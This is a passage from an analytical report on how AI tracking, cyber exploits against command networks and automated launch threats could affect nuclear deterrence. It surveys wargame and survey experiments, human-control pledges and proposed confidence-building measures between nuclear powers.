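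The researchers had described the exploit and the vulnerability in nearly identical terms, with the same uncertainties, but players tended to trust the exploit and play down the vulnerability. In the second scenario, just over 30 percent of the teams without an exploit wrote one into their plans, though nothing in their briefing suggested that it would work.

Confidence in the exploit also encouraged other attacks. In the second scenario, 43 teams wrote plans to disable Other State's nuclear forces. Twenty planned to use a cyberattack alone, 19 combined one with other means such as air strikes or special forces, and four planned no cyberattack. Many players thought the exploit was less escalatory than bombing because it was covert. But Other State might have seen a sudden loss of control over its nuclear weapons as the start of a nuclear attack.

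The vulnerability created a slower danger because many teams responded to it by giving lower-level commanders authority to launch or by automating the launch. One team ordered its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the command network, and planned to tell Other State about this order. A hacker, or perhaps a computer fault that looked like a hack, could then have started a nuclear war.

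There are several reasons for caution about these results:

- If the researchers divided the teams about evenly, only about nine used nuclear weapons: six with the exploit alone and three with both. It is very unlikely that all nine would have had the exploit by chance, but the difference between 21 and 11 percent could easily be chance.
- No opposing team played Other State, so nobody retaliated or called a bluff.
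- The exploit was deliberately extreme. Schneider and colleagues say such an attack is unlikely to exist unless a country has built a highly centralized command system with few backups.
- The two countries were equal in strength, whereas a conflict between the United States and North Korea would be very unequal.

The effect of doubt also depends on the kind of vulnerability. These teams feared that their weapons wouldn't launch, which made even a first strike look unreliable. One player said the team didn't use nuclear weapons because "we didn't think we'd be able to." By contrast, a country whose launchers an enemy can find can still fire them until the enemy destroys them. The game is therefore better evidence about hacking than about AI tracking, and the teams' restraint might not carry over to tracking. The finding about overconfidence probably would, since a government that believes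 it can track every launcher has the same temptation as one that believes it can block every launch order.

### Slower responses in China and Russia

A government that worries about its forces usually has years to respond. It can prepare to launch on warning, delegate authority, disperse its weapons or build more of them. Each of these measures protects the government's ability to retaliate, but can also make an accident more likely or frighten its rival.

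Building more weapons is the simplest response to better tracking. According to *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), China has about 600 warheads and is on course to reach about 1,500 by 2035. A first strike that destroyed 95 percent of 600 warheads would leave 30, as would one that destroyed 98 percent of 1,500. China could therefore keep the same retaliatory force despite a large improvement in American tracking. But the United States would then face a possible first strike with 1,500 warheads, which would give it a reason to build more of its own.

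China also appears to be preparing to respond faster. The Pentagon has said since 2020 that China is moving part of its force toward launch on warning, supported by new missile silos, early-warning satellites and radars. China says it would never use nuclear weapons first, and launching after detecting an attack would be consistent with that promise as long as the warning was true. Launch on warning would reduce the danger that American satellites pose to China's missiles but increase the danger from a false alarm.

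Russia has been able to launch on warning since Soviet times. Its published doctrine allows nuclear use after reliable information that ballistic missiles are on their way to Russia. In 2024, Russia extended this to large-scale launches of aircraft, cruise missiles or drones that cross its border. Russian warning officers therefore have more kinds of attack to identify, including attacks by drones that may be hard to tell from conventional weapons. After Ukraine's Spiderweb raid in 2025, satellite images showed some Russian bombers at more distant airfields. Dispersing bombers makes them harder to destroy all at once, but in a crisis it could look like preparation for an attack.

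Russia is developing nuclear-powered cruise missiles, underwater drones that carry nuclear weapons, hypersonic gliders and a nuclear-armed anti-satellite weapon. New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026.

There is little evidence that AI caused any of this. Schwartz and Horowitz describe Russia's new weapons as a way around missile defenses. The Pentagon's reports of a Chinese shift toward launch on warning began before the recent advances in AI. AI contributed little to Spiderweb. But it gives Russia and China another reason to continue, because they have to plan for the tracking capabilities their rivals may have in ten years.

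AI could also encourage countries to adopt launch on warning or delegate launch authority by speeding up conventional war. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that a country may fear losing so quickly that its leaders would have no time to think through a nuclear decision. It might then adopt either posture even if its missiles were well hidden.

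### Automated nuclear threats

Some governments might automate nuclear launch to frighten others rather than to protect themselves. A threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe if the country making it would also be destroyed. Schelling compared nuclear standoffs to a game of chicken, in which a driver can win by visibly throwing the steering wheel out of the car. In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) tested whether handing the launch decision to a computer would have a similar effect.

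The participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. President Putin threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against his troops. In one version he kept control of the decision, and in the other an AI system would launch automatically if Russian sensors detected such an attack. In both versions, British and American intelligence confirmed that Putin had given the order.

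The first experiment, in 2023, involved 800 members of the British public. Compared with those who read the other version, people who read about the automated threat thought Russian nuclear use was about 12 percentage points more likely if NATO attacked. They also thought an accidental launch was about 13 points more likely. Twenty percent of them strongly opposed attacking, compared with 11 percent of the other group. The automated threat didn't significantly increase support for military spending, perhaps because any Russian nuclear threat was already alarming enough.

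A second experiment, with about 1,060 people, removed a sentence saying that a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision. The automated threat was still more believable, but its effect on willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant.

In the third experiment, 117 members of the British Parliament each considered both versions. They were about nine points less likely to support attacking when the threat was automated. Yet they put the chance of Russian nuclear use at about 39 percent in both cases, and didn't think an accident was significantly more likely with automation. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have been less certain of their estimate for the automated system, or may have thought it would give them a better excuse for backing down.

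These results suggest that automation could give an aggressor some advantage, but they don't establish how large. The participants faced no real danger, and intelligence had removed the main doubt about the threat. In a real crisis, the target would have to judge whether the system existed, whether it was switched on, and whether Putin could secretly override it. Good intelligence could therefore make the threat more effective, because many leaders might dismiss it as a bluff if NATO's spies couldn't confirm the claim.

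An automated threat would also remove the doubt that made teams cautious in the wargame. A hacked sensor or a false reading could trigger a launch even if both governments wanted to avoid war. The Soviet Perimeter system, by contrast, was meant only for retaliation.

### Do secure states take fewer risks with AI?

Horowitz argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that a secure ability to retaliate makes countries more cautious with AI. A country that expects its submarines to survive an attack can keep slower procedures that rely more on people, while one that fears losing everything in the first few minutes may accept an unreliable AI system because it is fast.

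Horowitz writes that senior US officials have shown little enthusiasm for AI in core nuclear functions, while Russia has shown interest in uncrewed nuclear-armed submarines and bombers. He thinks North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, might also be tempted by automation. More recently, Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, reported that nuclear uses of AI were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. The department was still working on areas such as the cybersecurity of nuclear command and control, but it was putting more effort into AI for planning, intelligence and office work.

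This fits Horowitz's argument, but other explanations fit too. The Pentagon may expect quicker benefits from AI elsewhere. Horowitz notes that authoritarian leaders may like automation because they distrust their soldiers, which would also explain Russian or North Korean interest. With only nine nuclear-armed states, it is hard to separate the effect of insecurity from that of dictatorship. Russia also has a large arsenal and missile submarines, so for Horowitz's argument to apply, its government would have to feel much less secure than those forces would justify. Horowitz acknowledges that there isn't yet enough evidence to test such claims.

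He adds that the danger may change as people get used to the technology. At first they may trust it too much, as US Patriot missile crews did in 2003 when they relied on faulty identification and shot down friendly aircraft. After some failures they may trust it too little, even as it improves, and ignore a tool that could have exposed a false alarm. Eventually their expectations may match its performance. But AI is improving so quickly that officers may not learn from one system how far to trust the next.

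Horowitz's argument also concerns only a country's confidence that it can retaliate. A country with that confidence may have little reason to automate its launch orders, but if it is also sure that it can find its rival's launchers, it may still take more risks in a crisis. The wargame teams that had an exploit and no vulnerability were in roughly this position, and they were the most likely to use nuclear weapons.

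### Will deterrence hold?

Winter-Levy and Lalwani think nuclear deterrence will probably survive advances in AI. They told 80,000 Hours that to escape retaliation, a country would have to destroy its rival's weapons, disable the rival's command system or block the rival's missiles, with almost no room for failure. Lalwani doubts that a president would trust an AI system to locate all of China's nuclear weapons. Even after a breakthrough, the armed forces would need time to test the technology and change their plans.

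They also expect deterrence to limit what a country could gain from leading in AI. The United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's economic strength, yet they have struggled to force it to do anything it strongly opposes.

Their main exception is a period in which AI improves faster than a rival can adapt. The rival could fail to notice this, because software that extracted more from existing satellite images and intercepts might give no outward sign, unlike a network of sensors across an ocean. The danger would then come from the attacker's confidence, since the rival would have no reason to panic. The rival would also have no reason to move its launchers more often or build more decoys.

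The pace of AI progress in 2026 makes this exception more important. China's planned expansion will take until 2035, while a new AI model can improve image analysis in months. But a government can adopt cheap defenses, such as netting and dummy launchers, before it knows what its rival has achieved, so a window may be smaller than the technology gap suggests.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani are less optimistic about arms racing. They expect countries that feel exposed to build more warheads and decoys, and their rivals to respond. Defenses can also be expensive. Winter-Levy cites a possible cost of about $3.5 trillion over 20 years for an American system that might stop North Korea's long-range missiles but not a force as large as Russia's. Some precautions would directly increase the risk of accidents, such as having launcher crews drive faster or communicate less with headquarters, or giving commanders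 advance authority to fire.

Small increases in that risk add up. Suppose these precautions raised the chance of an accidental launch from 0.1 to 0.3 percent a year. Over 30 years, the chance of at least one such launch would rise from about 3 to about 9 percent, even if no government ever decided that striking first was worthwhile.

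## Measures that could preserve confidence

Some measures may protect a government's confidence with less danger than launch on warning, delegation or a bigger arsenal. A useful measure has to protect at least one of the four beliefs behind confidence in command and control: that forces and leaders would survive, that warnings are true, that orders would get through, and that nobody has compromised the people or systems. Governments will also ask whether they can check that a rival has adopted the measure, and what they would give up by adopting it themselves.

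### Promises of human control

On November 16, 2024, President Joe Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, agreed in Lima, Peru, on the need for human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons," according to a White House statement quoted in Reuters' *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024). New Hampshire Public Radio (2024) noted that China had never said this before. The Star's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024) reports that Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, did not think either country had been about to hand control to AI. The agreement therefore confirmed existing practice, and it did not define human control or provide for inspections.

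GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* describes an October 2024 memo in which the Biden administration barred the use of AI to get around launch procedures, though a later president can withdraw such a memo. In December 2024 Congress made it US policy that AI should not weaken the requirement for human action when the armed forces carry out a president's nuclear decision. The law doesn't set a technical test that software must pass.

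In December 2025 the UN General Assembly went further than Biden and Xi had. In resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), it demanded human control over the whole nuclear command system and urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies that put this into practice. The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, according to the United Nations, but it is not binding. Mennesson and Harjani (2026), in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, note that every nuclear-weapon state opposed it or abstained, though they think it gives governments a place to keep discussing the subject. Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor* lists the United States, Russia, Britain and France among the opponents at the committee stage. Britain and France voted no even though the text cites their own policy of human control.

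Diplomats made little further progress in 2026. An early draft of the final document for May's review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty mentioned human control and the risks of entangling nuclear and conventional forces. Negotiators dropped both passages, according to South Asia Monitor's *Slow Drift Towards Catastrophe*, and IndepthNews says that only Russia had opposed the AI language in earlier drafts. The conference then failed to agree on any document, largely because of a dispute over Iran. Associated Press' *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026) reported that the 75 countries that have joined the treaty banning nuclear weapons called for human control on December 4, but that all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted their meeting.

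### What a human decision leaves unprotected

Suppose software examines satellite images and reports that a rival's launchers have left their garrisons for war. A second program summarizes this for an intelligence briefing, and a third uses the summary to rank the president's options. The president has a few minutes to choose and orders a strike. If the launchers were dummies, or if the summary presented one report as three, the president was responding to a threat that did not exist, even though the government kept its promise that a human would make the decision.

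The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* similarly argues that it is unclear what human control means if leaders rely on AI-produced assessments, or if AI has sped up events so much that they need it to keep up.

Promises of human control over nuclear weapons differ in whether they could cover intelligence analysis. The Biden-Xi statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. The British and French policy quoted in the UN resolution covers "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions," and "informing" could include intelligence analysis. The United States used almost the same language in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, so its own commitment was broader than the one it later made with China.

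The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that governments need to turn the broad principle into operational safeguards. One safeguard might require an officer to examine the original sensor data before a warning reaches the president. Another might prohibit software from removing dissenting assessments from a summary. Rivals couldn't easily verify that either rule was being followed, but each would make a government's own warnings more reliable.

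### Comparing the measures

| Measure | Belief it mainly protects | Can a rival check it? | What the government gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews of command systems | People and systems are uncompromised | Only if the government shares the results | Money, and some secrecy inside the government |
| Independent sensors | Warnings are true | Partly, since large radars are visible | Money, and the efficiency of one shared system |
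| Records of where data came from | Warnings are true | No | Some speed |
| Non-digital backups | Orders would get through | No | Speed, and staff who have to keep practicing |
| Testing against deception | Warnings are true | No | Time, and possibly confidence in a favored system |
| More survivable forces | Forces would survive | Partly, by satellite | Money |
| Staying out of command networks | People and systems are uncompromised | Only by finding an intruder | Intelligence, and a possible way to block a launch |
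| Limits on tracking submarines | Forces would survive | Rarely | A possible way to reduce damage in a war |
| Not targeting leaders | Leaders would survive | Only after someone breaks the promise | The option of a decapitation strike |
| Crisis links | Warnings are true | Yes, by using them | Very little |
| Notification of launches and exercises | Warnings are true | Yes, by watching for unannounced ones | Some secrecy and surprise |

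### What a government can do alone

A government can make its own command system safer without a rival's consent. The Nuclear Threat Initiative recommends fail-safe reviews, which are regular, independent studies of how nuclear and related systems could lead to accidental, mistaken or unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. The United States carried one out in the early 1990s, and by 1997 its missile submarines had coded locks, which they had previously lacked. Congress ordered another review in 2021.

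AI makes reviews of nuclear command and control harder. Reviewers used to assume that a system would behave largely as designed and that testers could check it adequately. An update to an AI model can change its behavior in ways nobody intended, so a review might be out of date within months. A reviewer could start by listing every point at which AI affects a warning, an assessment or an order, including in intelligence agencies that don't consider themselves part of nuclear command.

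Independent sensors help only if their errors are independent too, as the earlier calculation on alarms showed. If satellite and radar data both pass through the same software, a government needs at least one route around it. Officers at a radar station could telephone their observations to people who have not yet read the software's conclusion. Orders also need a separate route, such as a simple radio with printed codes. Such equipment is slow, and it works in a crisis only if crews practice with it often.

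Records of where data came from can expose tampering. A satellite can calculate a short code from each image and sign it with a secret digital key. If someone changes even one pixel, the code no longer matches the image. A valid signature proves that the image came from the satellite unaltered, unless an intruder has stolen the key. The launcher in the image could still be a decoy. The record should also include the date and the original source, so that software can recognize when three reports are based on the same alert. Intelligence agencies may object that this would expose their informants, but a code number for each informant would be enough to reveal duplicates.

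To be 95 percent sure that software misses fewer than one launcher in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 independent trials without a miss, because 0.999^3,000 is about 0.05. Even then, the result applies only to the kinds of concealment they tried. A separate team whose job is to fool the software would find more weaknesses than its developers would. Officers can also practice with false data, but only on equipment isolated from the real warning system, because a training tape caused NORAD's false alarm in 1979.

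More survivable forces give a government the most protection, because they let it wait when it can't tell whether a warning is true. If a rival has a 30 percent chance of following each patrolling submarine, and the outcomes are independent, it has a 9 percent chance of following both submarines when two are on patrol. A second patrol is expensive and, if it puts more warheads at sea, may alarm the rival. Quieter submarines, tunnels and netting protect existing weapons without adding more, so they are less likely to start an arms race.

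### Staying out of command networks

James Acton and other analysts have proposed that nuclear-armed states promise not to hack one another's nuclear command systems. A promise only not to damage these systems would still allow spying, and a victim often can't tell spying software from software meant for an attack. A promise not to enter the systems at all would be clearer, because planting any code in them would break it.

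India and Pakistan made a similar promise about physical attacks in 1988, when they agreed not to attack each other's nuclear installations. They have exchanged lists of those installations every January since 1992. A list of command networks would be more sensitive, since it could show a hacker where to look. Governments could instead name broad functions, such as missile warning and the transmission of launch orders. But some networks also serve conventional forces, and a country at war would be reluctant to leave those alone.

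The United States and China show little sign of making such a promise. After meeting Xi in May 2026, President Trump told reporters that he had raised cybersecurity and that Xi had brought up American attacks, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. China announced that the two countries would hold talks on AI, but CSIS had seen no similar announcement from Washington.

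A government that kept a promise to stay out of a rival's nuclear command and control systems would lose one way of learning that no attack was coming. The promise is therefore most useful to governments that have other ways of finding this out.

### Submarines and leaders

During the Cold War, some analysts proposed sanctuaries where missile submarines could patrol without being hunted. Russia and China already keep many of these submarines in protected waters near home, so the idea might suit them. But agreeing to a sanctuary in the South China Sea would look like accepting Chinese control over an area that many countries use, and attack submarines could shelter there too. A rival could also enter a sanctuary secretly, and the defender could prove it only by detecting the intruder and revealing how well its own sensors work.

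A narrower rule could ban conduct that both sides can observe. The US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 forbids ships to simulate attacks on the other side's ships, and crews can see violations. A similar rule might forbid close pursuit with active sonar, which the pursued submarine can hear. The rule wouldn't prevent quiet pursuit, but it would remove one kind of threatening behavior.

A ban on tracking leaders would be harder to justify, because intelligence services follow leaders partly to learn whether they are preparing for war. Governments could more plausibly promise not to kill the leaders of a nuclear-armed state during a conventional war. Such a promise might matter most to North Korea, whose law requires a nuclear strike if an attack endangers Kim Jong Un's command system. A US executive order already bans assassination, but US governments have not treated it as protecting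 enemy commanders in wartime. Kim would have little reason to trust an American promise after the United States joined the war in which Israel killed Ali Khamenei.

### Hotlines and advance notice

During the Cuban missile crisis, Washington needed almost 12 hours to receive and decode one of Khrushchev's messages. The next year, Washington and Moscow set up a direct link, which operators test every hour. It carried text, which gives leaders a written record and time to think. Text with secret authentication codes is also harder to fake than a familiar voice, which is now easy to clone.

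A crisis communication link is useful only if leaders use it. In March 2022, India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan and publicly admitted it two days later, although the two armies had a hotline. In February 2023, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. A link may also fail if an attack damages satellites or cables. The Institute for Security and Technology, which published Cortino's *IST at STRATCOM* (2026), is working on CATALINK, a global communications system designed to keep working in a crisis.

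Advance notice of launches can prevent false alarms. Under a 1988 agreement, the United States and Russia tell each other at least 24 hours before they launch a long-range ballistic missile. But the notice has to reach the people watching the sensors. In January 1995, Russian radar crews detected a Norwegian research rocket that they thought might be an American missile, and officers brought President Boris Yeltsin his nuclear briefcase. Norway had told Russia's foreign ministry about the launch weeks earlier, but the message had not reached the crews.

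Governments could also give rivals advance notice of exercises in which many launchers leave their garrisons, announcing the dates and the rough number of vehicles but not the routes. A rival would be less likely to mistake the movement for preparations for war. It might still suspect that the exercise was cover for an attack, so notice works best alongside other evidence.

### What ended with New START

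New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia each to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the treaty also provided for short-notice inspections and regular data exchanges, and banned interference with the satellites and other technical means each side used to monitor it. buzb.uz's *New START expires* reports more than 300 inspections and 25,000 notifications over ten years.

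Most verification under New START had stopped before the treaty expired on February 5, 2026. The pandemic halted inspections in 2020, and they never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the United States then stopped sharing data too. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* reports that in September 2025 Vladimir Putin offered to keep to the numerical limits for another year, but without verification. Trump declined the offer and called for a new treaty, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026).

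*After New START* (2026) notes that without inspections, the United States depends mainly on satellites and other remote sensors. AI can help analysts count silos in satellite images, but it can't show how many warheads are under a missile's nose cone. Inspectors could count the warheads on a missile they had chosen. If analysts see 300 missiles that can each carry one to four warheads, the total could be from 300 to 1,200 based on the images alone. A cautious planner may prepare for 1,200.

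The end of the ban on interference could matter more in a crisis. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* warns that if a warning satellite went blind, analysts might now suspect that an attack had begun. While the ban was in force, they had more reason to consider a technical fault first. In a 1971 agreement that has no expiry date, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of signs of interference with their warning systems if this could create a risk of nuclear war. That agreement still offers some protection, but it does not ban interference.

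Washington and Moscow could restore the ban without agreeing on new warhead limits. Each would benefit if its satellites were safer, and neither would have to admit inspectors. They would still have to attribute any interference to the right country, and each would give up an option its armed forces might want in a conventional war.

### If nobody can check, why promise?

Arms control has usually depended on things that inspectors can measure. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) gives the example of a 1987 treaty that banned one Soviet missile but allowed another that looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. No similar measurement can show that a government has stopped spying or that its AI will behave safely, so a government that cheated could gain an advantage over one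 that kept its word.

Countries can sometimes check whether a promise not to hack them is being kept by looking for intrusions into their own networks. In 2015 Xi Jinping and President Barack Obama agreed not to steal trade secrets by hacking. The security company FireEye later reported a sharp fall in break-ins by suspected Chinese groups, although the fall had begun before the agreement. US officials later accused China of breaking it. This record suggests that outsiders can partly monitor such a promise but can't count on it to last. Intruders are harder to find in a nuclear command network, so a government should defend its network as strongly as it would without a promise.

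Fujimoto and Benz suggest that it may be too early for formal AI arms control, and point to confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation rather than agreed limits. Many of the measures above also work without trust. If Russia improves its warning system, the United States becomes safer from a Russian mistake, even if it cannot inspect the work.

### Does deterrence need counterforce?

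Supporters of counterforce argue that the United States should not give up ways of finding and destroying a rival's nuclear weapons. These capabilities could save millions of lives if deterrence failed. They may also make American promises to allies more believable, since a president might be more willing to defend Seoul or Warsaw if the enemy could do less damage to the United States in return.

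In the earlier example, fully trusted AI tracking cut a government's expected loss from striking first from 95 points to 60. If the government would strike first in any war, tracking reduces its overall expected loss unless the tracking also makes war more than about 58 percent likelier (95/60 is about 1.58). For example, if tracking raised the chance of war from 1 percent to 1.5 percent, the expected loss would fall from 0.95 points to 0.9. If it raised the chance to 2 percent, the loss would rise to 1.2. At 70 percent trust in the tracking, the threshold drops from 58 percent to about 35 percent.

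Nobody knows how much tracking changes the chance of war, so the calculation can't settle the dispute. The advantage from tracking may also be temporary, because a rival that feels exposed can build more weapons. Russia has many ways to retaliate, so the United States would give up little by accepting narrow limits there. It would give up more against North Korea because it has a better chance of destroying most of North Korea's nuclear force, but fear of a disarming strike may also be most dangerous there. The best compromise with North Korea may be to keep some counterforce weapons but avoid moves that look like the start of a strike on Kim Jong Un or his command system.

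### When openness helps an attacker

If a country truthfully declares that it has 60 mobile launchers, an attacker that has found 60 knows it can stop looking. Without the declaration, the attacker would have to wonder whether there were 20 more. China therefore has good reason to be wary of American proposals for openness, because it has long relied on an attacker's doubts to protect its force.

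China has rejected talks on these terms. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that China's disarmament chief told the conference China had "no interest" in a US proposal for multilateral talks and accused Washington of trying to shift its responsibilities onto others. According to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*, Trump said he had received a positive response from Xi on "denuclearization" that month, but China's foreign minister did not mention nuclear arms control when describing the visit.

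China could start with smaller disclosures than a full count of its arsenal. It notified the United States before testing a long-range missile over the Pacific in September 2024, which revealed very little about where its other missiles were. It could also share information about silos that satellites have already found. In return, the United States could give notice of large exercises or accept limits on pursuing Chinese submarines. As China's arsenal grows, declaring its size should become less risky, and Washington may become more likely to overestimate it.
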